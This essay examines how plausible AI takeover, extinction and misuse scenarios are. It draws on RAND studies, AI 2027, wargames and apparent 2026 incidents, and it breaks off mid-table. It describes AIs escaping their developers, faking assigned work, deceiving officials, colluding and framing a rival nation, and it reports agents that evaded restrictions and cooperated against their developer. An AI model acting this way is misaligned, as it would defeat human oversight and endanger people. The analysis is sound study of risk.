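Critics doubt that an AI could gain physical power by recruiting human followers. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers largely through their personal presence, speeches and earlier successes, and an AI that communicates by text or video may not inspire the same loyalty. A human front man could give the speeches, but then the AI would depend on him to keep the followers loyal. Bribes and threats would help, though successful leaders have seldom relied on them alone. Critics also ask where an AI would learn to manage people, a skill humans take years to learn from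 one another.

Kokotajlo replies that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne through loyal officials, though he admits that such officials sometimes rebel. He also thinks a charismatic AI could lead openly, and mentions Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. An AI could learn the skills because it would have read much of the internet and talked to millions of people.

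There is now little doubt that AI can learn to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

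The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Nothing in these results suggests that the AI had a secret method of persuasion.

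The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months they could detect no effect on donations. One conversation evidently isn't enough to win lasting support. But an AI adviser might talk to the same official every day, and an official who changes his mind can't always undo what he has approved. These results make it easier to believe a story like *AI 2027*, in which AI wins over officials who already want to agree with it. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could talk a stranger into treason, because giving away 20 pence costs almost nothing and the participants had agreed to chat. An AI also has to reach the person it wants to persuade, and messaging platforms may get stricter about who can use them.

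### How much new technology the story needs

A story can drop most of the human helpers if it gives the AI better technology. Yudkowsky's 2022 nanotechnology story needs only one helper, who doesn't know an AI is involved. The AI emails designs to a company that makes biological molecules to order, then pays or persuades the helper to mix what arrives. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that reproduce using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence would have a better plan.

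Nobody has built either the factory or the machines. Living cells show that microscopic machinery can copy itself, but that doesn't mean an AI could design a new kind that works the first time. Critics point out that people take years to make complicated things. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip factory costs billions of dollars. A weapon that must work on the first attempt needs testing, and simulations can't replace all of it because they depend on data that nobody has collected yet. Doing all this in secret would be even harder.

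Kokotajlo bases his answer on the view that intelligence can partly replace experiments. He points out that people who play a video game as fast as possible finish it far sooner than good ordinary players, even without exploiting bugs. An AI may also have many powerful technologies to choose from, and it needs only one that takes few experiments to develop. He guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots would take between a day and five years.

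Budgets and politics probably took up part of the F-35's fifteen years, and an AI might avoid those delays. But the comparison with video games supports the critics more than it supports Kokotajlo, because the fastest players have usually played the same game hundreds of times, while the AI in Yudkowsky's story gets one attempt at something nobody has done. The point about choosing among many technologies is stronger. Having many options makes it more likely that some breakthrough will succeed, but it doesn't make the one in the story likely. The story therefore works as an illustration of what a superintelligence might do but would be a poor forecast.

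Holden Karnofsky's argument from numbers, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), assumes no exotic weapons and no superintelligence. It needs only an AI that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely. Training such an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains it can afford to run a great many copies. Using a report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives

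10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years of work. The computing that went into training would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year, or about 6% as many workers as there are people of working age. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million of them, far more than the soldiers in any army.

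These AI workers are all inside computers. To become a physical threat, they need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and build equipment without being switched off. Human allies might rent it for them. Or the AIs might take over their own company's servers and fake their assigned work, though the company would expect results from chips it had paid for. Once the headquarters had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

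Karnofsky also assumes, for simplicity, that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and will work together. The Hugging Face agents did cooperate against OpenAI's wishes, but they were cooperating on a test. Hundreds of millions of copies would have to keep a much bigger secret, possibly for years, and a single copy could expose them by telling the truth. They would also have to wait for deliveries and construction like everyone else. Having so many copies makes the thinking and earning stages much more plausible, but it helps less with the building stage.

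The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) falls somewhere between these two. A company called Galvanic runs Sable on an enormous number of chips to solve hard mathematical problems, and a new way of thinking in parallel makes it far more capable almost overnight. Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money, and works through people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. Later it causes a pandemic that leaves survivors with cancer. The survivors give AI more chips to look for treatments and more robots to replace the workers who have died. Technology as exotic as Yudkowsky's nanomachines appears only near the end.

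Reviewers objected mostly to the beginning. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and shares many of the book's worries, thought the sudden leap in ability made the story less believable. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, criticised the book for relying on such a leap without properly defending it. The middle is more convincing because Sable gets money and helpers in ways that criminals already use, and people have an understandable reason to give it robots. But without the leap, Sable would probably have rivals of similar ability, and the story would have to explain why none of them interfered.

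### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND published the most detailed study of the last step, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

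The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways an AI might start a nuclear war, the first threat the RAND team considered. A government might give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI might deceive officials with false messages or sensor readings, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if the AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everybody or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

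Next came pathogens. If a disease killed 99.99% of a world population of 8.2 billion, one person in 10,000 would survive:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 alive, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. The team thought an attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not say whether humanity was likely to end this way, and could not rule it out.

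The third test was geoengineering, which here means heating the planet on purpose. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. The RAND team called deliberate heating "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their own hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. Releasing that much gas would be very hard to hide. In 2019 atmospheric scientists traced illegal emissions of a single banned gas to eastern China, even though these came to only a few thousand tonnes a year.

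From the three tests the team drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems that pose the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone

An AI lacking any one of these would fail, according to Scientific American, although Vermeer accepts that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The team tested its three methods mostly one at a time. It acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, and that a small group of survivors might die out in the next natural disaster. The study shows that killing everyone is much harder than most stories make it look, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't do it.

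### Why control is easier than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to three methods that three researchers had thought of. Its main objection is that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's population. The reply argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people, or have some of them kill others.

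Several of RAND's obstacles do disappear if the AI's goal is only control. It doesn't have to reach remote islands or kill 99.9999% of people, and people can keep running the power stations. But Rotterdam is a favorable example, because the Dutch had already been fighting an invading army for several days, and that army was there to take over the country when they surrendered. An AI without soldiers or robots could do terrible damage and still have no one to take over the country. It would need either its own machines or a government willing to act for it.

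A takeover story also has to explain how the AI keeps control, which an extinction story does not. A conquered population can hide weapons, sabotage factories and wait for its rulers to make a mistake. It may also get outside help, as the Dutch did when they were freed after five years of German occupation because other countries had kept fighting. The AI might hold on to power through constant surveillance, or because it has defeated everyone who could help the people it rules.

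A commenter objected that the reply had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't justify citing the study as evidence that a takeover is implausible. Carlsmith's premise about humanity losing power, for instance, can be true while everyone is still alive.

### Running the world without people

RAND's last requirement rules out many extinction stories. The team wrote that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that releases a plague a week after escaping its developers would soon lose its electricity.

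An AI without human help would need electricity most urgently, because most power stations need fuel and staff, and a data centre's backup generators have limited fuel. Repairs would come next, since pumps, cables and cooling systems often break. New chips could wait longest. If 10% of the AI's chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. An AI with robots that could look after solar panels and replace broken parts might therefore get rid of people before it could make chips, as long as it learned to make them within a decade or so. Making chips would be a huge undertaking, because a chip factory relies on machines, chemicals and spare parts from specialised suppliers in many countries.

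Some stories explain how the AI gains physical power. In *AI 2027*, the AIs wait until robots can do the work. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a social media AI that orders a fleet of robots for an entertainment show and has one of them bribe and frighten an employee of another company into stealing a more capable AI. The two AIs win a world war with the help of human supporters. They then keep the survivors comfortable while quietly building a robot economy that can run without people, and kill everyone only after that. The order of events makes sense, but the AIs need a lot of human help to win the war.

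Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story replaces human industry with machines that can already feed and copy themselves. The same unproven invention also kills humanity, so if it is impossible, the story fails at two necessary steps.

An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore its need for human workers. But it might then stop working before it had hunted down the last survivors, which RAND thinks extinction would require. Any other AI that needs human workers has a reason to take control first and kill people later, if at all. People could also watch for attempts to replace those workers, because robot-run factories that build more robots, and the robot-run mines and power plants that supply them, would be large and visible long before they could replace the human economy.

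### Losing control without a seizure

In some stories the AI needs no route to power, because people hand power over bit by bit for ordinary reasons. Paul Christiano describes one in the first part of "What failure looks like" (2019). It's easier to train AI to improve something we can measure than something we care about. If a police force uses AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, the AI may do so partly by discouraging people from reporting them. In his story, as AI runs more of the world, the measurements keep improving while the things people wanted get worse. Eventually the systems are so complicated and entrenched that people can't correct them.

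Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, most people lose that source of money. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can use their profits to influence it.

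This could leave people rich or poor. If the economy grows twentyfold and people's spending only doubles, everyone is better off, but consumer spending falls from 70% of the economy to 7%, and most of what the economy makes is for somebody or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford food. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story that ends this way, with solar panels covering the farmland. In their story, people also give robots the right to vote, and mass starvation comes within years of household robots becoming common, which is far too fast for a story about gradual change.

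Gradual stories have to assume that AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly all work, including physical work, and that anyone who insists on human workers or human decisions loses out to those who don't. They also have to assume that people fail to reverse the process for decades, even though they can see it happening and still have votes and armies for much of that time. They don't need a secret plan, a sudden leap in ability or a new weapon, and most of the AIs in them can do exactly what their owners ask.

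The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, though history suggests there would be strikes, new political parties and perhaps violence. He is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They answer that the companies that profit from it would have the money to shape laws and public opinion.

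Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can also live on income that needs few workers. Many of these countries are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and most of its people share in the wealth. This suggests that losing economic importance weakens people's political power without necessarily ending it, and that much depends on the institutions they have when the change begins. The comparison is limited because even Norway's oil industry needs Norwegian workers, and there has not yet been a country where nobody's work is needed.

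## Checking how governments, companies and other AIs would respond

Jedlička's complaint that nobody in these accounts fights back applies to sudden takeovers as well as gradual ones. While an AI collects money, helpers and factories, rivals can steal its code, armies can bomb its data centres, and another AI can report it. If a story depends on none of them acting, the writer has to explain why they don't.

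### Whether the world is in equilibrium

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, turns this idea into a test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). It challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer should keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If a government in the story could gain by breaking a treaty and doesn't, the writer must explain why or change the plot. The group designed the test for policies, but it works equally well on takeover stories.

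An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in the simplest version they end up sabotaging each other. A similar game with invented scores shows why. The American score comes first in each pair.

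| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the US gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If China races, the US gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused.

A story in which the two countries pause needs something that changes these scores, such as inspection. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a country that races in secret, and the other country starts racing too if they catch it. A country that cheats gets 4 if it escapes notice and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 4 − 2q. An honest country gets 3, so cheating scores worse on average once q is above 50%.

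Fear of a shared danger can also lead countries to pause. Suppose each country that races creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 points. Racing alone now brings 2.5 points instead of 4, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Root also finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. But leaders respond to the danger they believe in, so a president who expects a reduction of only half a point will still race.

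### What the test exposes

The AI Futures Project lists six weaknesses that a written scenario can bring to light:

- The proposal is an "applause light", such as a call for democratic AI development with no plan behind it.
- It relies on a bad analogy. Retraining has helped workers whom machines replaced, but it won't help if AI can also do the new jobs.
- Nobody has thought through its consequences. "Beat China" leaves open what the winner should do with its lead before China catches up.
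- It makes optimistic assumptions, often that somebody will ignore their own interests.
- Its parts contradict each other. When the group drafted a pause agreed by the US and China, it realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.
- It misses the main problem.

The group uses legal liability to illustrate the last weakness. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, and everything else happens as in *AI 2027*. The law may stop OpenBrain from releasing some risky products. But by late 2027 the company is using Agent-4 internally to speed up research fifty-fold, and nobody outside has a loss to sue over. OpenBrain would still give up its lead by shutting Agent-4 down, and no court would be left to award damages if Agent-4 took over. The committee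 therefore faces almost the same choice as it would without the law.

The group accepts two good answers from supporters of liability. Supporters may be worried mainly about misuse, where the courts survive to enforce the law. Or they may see liability as one small part of a larger set of policies. In that case, the group suggests that they find a scenario in which the law does matter and then ask how far it departs from the most likely story.

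The AI Futures Project also concedes that the method has drawbacks. A scenario doesn't show which details matter or how confident its author is, and a busy official can read a list of principles much faster. Writing a scenario can make people more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped. Perhaps the biggest risk is becoming attached to one future, so a good policy should also work in many others. Passing is only a minimum standard for a proposal, as a proper blueprint is for a builder's bid.

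### Leaders who ignore their interests

One reader objected that the equilibrium test is useless when leaders act on ego or whim, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls as examples. The reader was sure that a personal insult from Xi Jinping would change American policy on AI, even though in theory it shouldn't, since the country's interests would remain the same.

The group had allowed for some of this in a footnote. Actors may fail to pursue their interests because they are ignorant, cannot coordinate or haven't thought of every option, and the writer only has to state the reason. A reply in the AI Futures Project's discussion describes the test as a "sanity check", not a claim that the real world is in equilibrium. A plan that needs the president to behave irrationally may still be reasonable if there is an argument that he will be irrational in the way the plan requires.

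That answer seems right, and it applies to takeover stories too. If humanity loses only because a president makes a foolish decision, that decision is a necessary step and needs its own probability. Some decisions also seem irrational only because the storyteller treats a country as one person. A deal with China might be good for the United States but lose a president the next election. Another reader pointed out that many scenarios fail because nobody in them has the authority to order a pause or enforce it.

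### Giving the roles to other people

A storyteller who controls every character can easily make them cooperate with the plot. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments, companies and sometimes the AI, and each tries to get what their character wants. The players often think of moves that a single author would have missed.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, some of them secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out the results, often with dice.

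The companies nearly always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until the end. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing its most advanced AI. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, but usually at least one team broke the agreement. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they arose instead of preparing for them.

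In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI the chance to delay using it. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the arguments about AI risk well. Some games went better because the players had agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had an AI that powerful.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four two-hour exercises in which players, including current and former officials, played advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, robots and drones and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

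The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. An AI that could make its attack look Chinese might therefore set its two strongest opponents against each other, which makes the deception in *AI 2027* more believable. The players also found some measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

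Time pressure also mattered. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise. Players who thought that the first country to build human-level AI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

### Why the games can't supply probabilities

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are limited evidence of what would happen in reality. The designers built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. Three of the designers also ran the games and wrote up the results, and written records existed for only 17 of the 43. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and many were already interested in AI risk. They also had to guess how Chinese leaders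 would behave.

In an exercise based on *AI 2027*, dice decide some of the most important questions. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that a roll determined his character's values. The result was an AI willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's. If the designers had made that result twice as likely, about twice as many games would have had such an AI, but this would have taught nobody anything about real AIs. Adler also notes that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's.

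Running more games doesn't solve this. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations, but if they share an unrealistic assumption, their results will reflect it. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises run while it was being written, so a later exercise that starts from its story and ends the same way is hardly independent confirmation.

The games are better at showing that a response is possible. If several groups of players attack the leader in a race, a story in which no rival considers attacking needs an explanation. In *AI 2027*, part of the explanation is that China is only two months behind and can hope to catch up.

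### Giving the defenders superintelligence too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the story fails this kind of test. He says the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and people with technology that good should be much harder to kill in 2030.

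Buterin's main example is the biological attack. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once when they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 lowers that to about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case. Buterin also expects constant genetic testing of the environment to detect a new virus before it has infected everyone unnoticed.

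He expects defenders to win in computer security in the long run. An AI that finds flaws gives attackers an advantage if only they have it, but if everyone has it, developers can find the flaws before releasing their software. He admits this is more optimistic than the usual expert view. He also wants people to have their own loyal AI systems that warn them about manipulation. In a short crisis, it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions from manipulation.

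These defences can deter an AI without being perfect. The theorem-proving AI described earlier tried to take over only if its chance of success was above 60%. If three independent defences each have a 30% chance of stopping it, its chance of getting past all three is 0.7³, or about 34%, which is too low for it to try.

Defence may take longer than attack, because an attacker chooses the time and place, while defenders have to install filters and sensors in an enormous number of buildings and persuade people to pay for them. Buterin agrees that some of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI should be able to install lamps and filters.

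That answer runs into a harder problem, because in *AI 2027* the second-strongest AI, DeepCent-2, makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of protecting people. By 2030, Consensus-1 has replaced both. If Consensus-1 also operates the sensors, the three defences fail together and the 34% becomes 100%. Buterin recognises this danger, and his argument assumes that Consensus-1 doesn't control every local security force, can't hack all their defences at once, and hasn't convinced people that they need no protection.

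His criticism is therefore strongest against stories such as "Brain-in-a-box", if they never explain why the technology that made one AI so powerful doesn't help anyone else. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where every leading AI is misaligned, but it shows how much that story depends on this assumption.

### Whether AIs would check one another

Buterin hopes that several powerful AIs would keep each other in check, and he considers a single dominant AI a danger even if its developers mean well. In the game Intelligence Rising, by contrast, having several advanced AIs adds to the danger. Several teams often finish their most advanced AI at the same time, each team rolls separately to determine whether its AI is safe, and the game ends badly if any of them is unsafe.

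These views correspond to the two gates of a fault tree, OR and AND. Suppose there are two AIs, each with an independent 30% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe (OR), the risk is 51%. If a loyal AI can always stop a misaligned one, both have to be misaligned (AND), and the risk is 9%. Which figure is closer depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier, and partly on how independent the AIs are. Two copies of the same model will probably share any hidden goal, which would make the risk about 30% under either gate.

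Misaligned AIs might also betray each other. Suppose a second theorem-proving AI discovers the first one's plan. It can report the plan and go on to prove 60,000 theorems for its owners, or join in and get 50,000, half of the 100,000 that a successful takeover would bring. Reporting is better for it even if the plan is certain to work. But if its owners are about to replace it and it expects to prove only 5,000 more, joining is better whenever the chance of success is above 10%.

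A story about AIs colluding should explain what each one gets and why it trusts the others to keep their promises. *AI 2027* does this fairly well, since its two AIs design a common successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. Developers could make such bargains harder by training AIs separately, limiting their private communication and rewarding those that report a plot.

The best evidence so far of how other AIs would respond comes from the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and it isn't encouraging. Hundreds cooperated, and although a few considered alerting people, none tried to. But they all came from one company and had similar tasks, so they had little reason to compete. We don't yet know whether AIs from rival companies would behave the same way.

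### How people responded in 2026

Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people would be scared by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism. This happened in 2026, and companies and governments had to respond to real warnings.

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success, on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the hacking ability it calls "Critical", but restricted access to the most dangerous skills. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. Reuters, citing the *Wall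 Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's record on pausing is mixed. Semafor reported that in February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The game with the invented scores would predict this, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Yet in August, after incidents of its own, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

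The companies also tried to coordinate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of progress together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Governments did less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reported over the summer that the White House had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing new models, which he thought was voluntary in name only. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Days earlier, according to the Associated Press, Trump had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The United States and China did agree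 to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. It could help with the problem that divided RAND's players, because each government could ask the other whether it was really behind an attack.

This record counts against stories in which an AI openly misbehaves and nobody reacts. It also gives some reason to doubt that real companies would behave like the teams in Intelligence Rising, none of which delayed its most advanced AI over an imminent danger. But the players were deciding about an AI that could win the game, and a company gives up much less by shelving one product. The companies may also have been protecting themselves from lawsuits, investigations and further embarrassment, so the pauses don't show that they would act against their own interests.

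The events fit best with the slower takeover stories, in which people respond to each problem with a limited fix and then carry on. They give little support to stories that depend on governments quickly imposing a binding halt, whether those stories end in rescue or in a well-managed transition. The evidence on *AI 2027* is mixed. OpenAI held back a model that had failed its tests, while the committee in the story keeps Agent-4 running. But the committee has only ambiguous signs that Agent-4 is hiding something, and OpenAI was responding to agents that had openly broken the rules.

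## Judging stories in which people misuse AI

The AI's motive is often the hardest part of a takeover story to believe. A misuse story needs only a human motive, and some people have already tried to kill large numbers of strangers. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A misuse story therefore has to show how AI would help such a group succeed where it would otherwise fail.

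The AI in the story doesn't have to be misaligned or superintelligent. The necessary steps are these:

- Intent: a person or group wants to cause great harm or seize power, and is prepared to act.
- Access: they can use a model that is capable enough to help.
- Uplift: the model really does raise their chance of success.
- Remaining skills and materials: they get whatever the AI can't supply, such as equipment, practice and supplies.
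- Failure of safeguards and response: developers, suppliers, police and health services don't stop the attack or contain the damage.

An attacker's access to a model is easiest to explain when anyone can download it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several such models and found that they were nearly as capable as the leading models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. But she calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards a biological attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

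Her team proposes four layers of defence: limiting access to dangerous information, screening orders for genetic material, detecting misuse early, and responding fast enough to contain an attack and identify the attacker. If each layer independently stopped half of the attempts that reached it, only one in sixteen would get through. Real layers aren't independent, because a group clever enough to get around one is more likely to get around the next. Identifying attackers works mainly as a deterrent, and it won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

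### The criteria that OpenAI and the EU use

AI companies have to decide which misuse stories deserve expensive precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains five tests for this. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the AI to severe harm
- measurable, meaning that tests of the AI's abilities can closely track the danger
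- severe, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer serious injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new, meaning that the same people could not have done this, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it

A story in which a small group uses a downloaded model to make a pathogen passes all five if the model really helps. A story about a wave of AI-written scam emails would probably fail at least one, because criminals ran email scams before 2021 and banks can refund some of the losses.

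OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines two levels for each. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work by itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

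The framework dates from April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties in May 2026, it said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it promised a revision, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, but it was still applying the existing levels in September.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the five tests cover only specific, named, measurable threats. This is a weakness, since not knowing how to measure a danger doesn't make it smaller. OpenAI partly concedes the point by keeping a second list of risks that it studies but tracks less closely. A story that fails the measurability test may therefore still be plausible.

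The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with EU law, takes a different approach. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories must write scenarios, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. As Chin quotes it, the Code defines this modelling as "specifying pathways" through which a risk from a model might materialise, so a scenario that described a frightening outcome but no path to it would not meet the definition.

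Manipulation is on the EU's list but not among the three risks OpenAI tracks most closely. It would have trouble passing OpenAI's last test, since propaganda usually causes harm slowly and people can respond to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is about the company's legal duties, does cover manipulation.

### How uplift and access combine

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how the steps of a misuse story work together:

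expected successful attacks = people with intent × share who try × chance of success

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, 5% of them try each year, and each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. That makes 50 attempts and 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one success every ten years. Then a company releases a model that raises the chance of success to 0.6% for anyone who uses it, an uplift of 0.4 percentage points.

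| Situation (invented numbers) | Calculation | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 1,000 × 5% × 0.2% | 0.10 |
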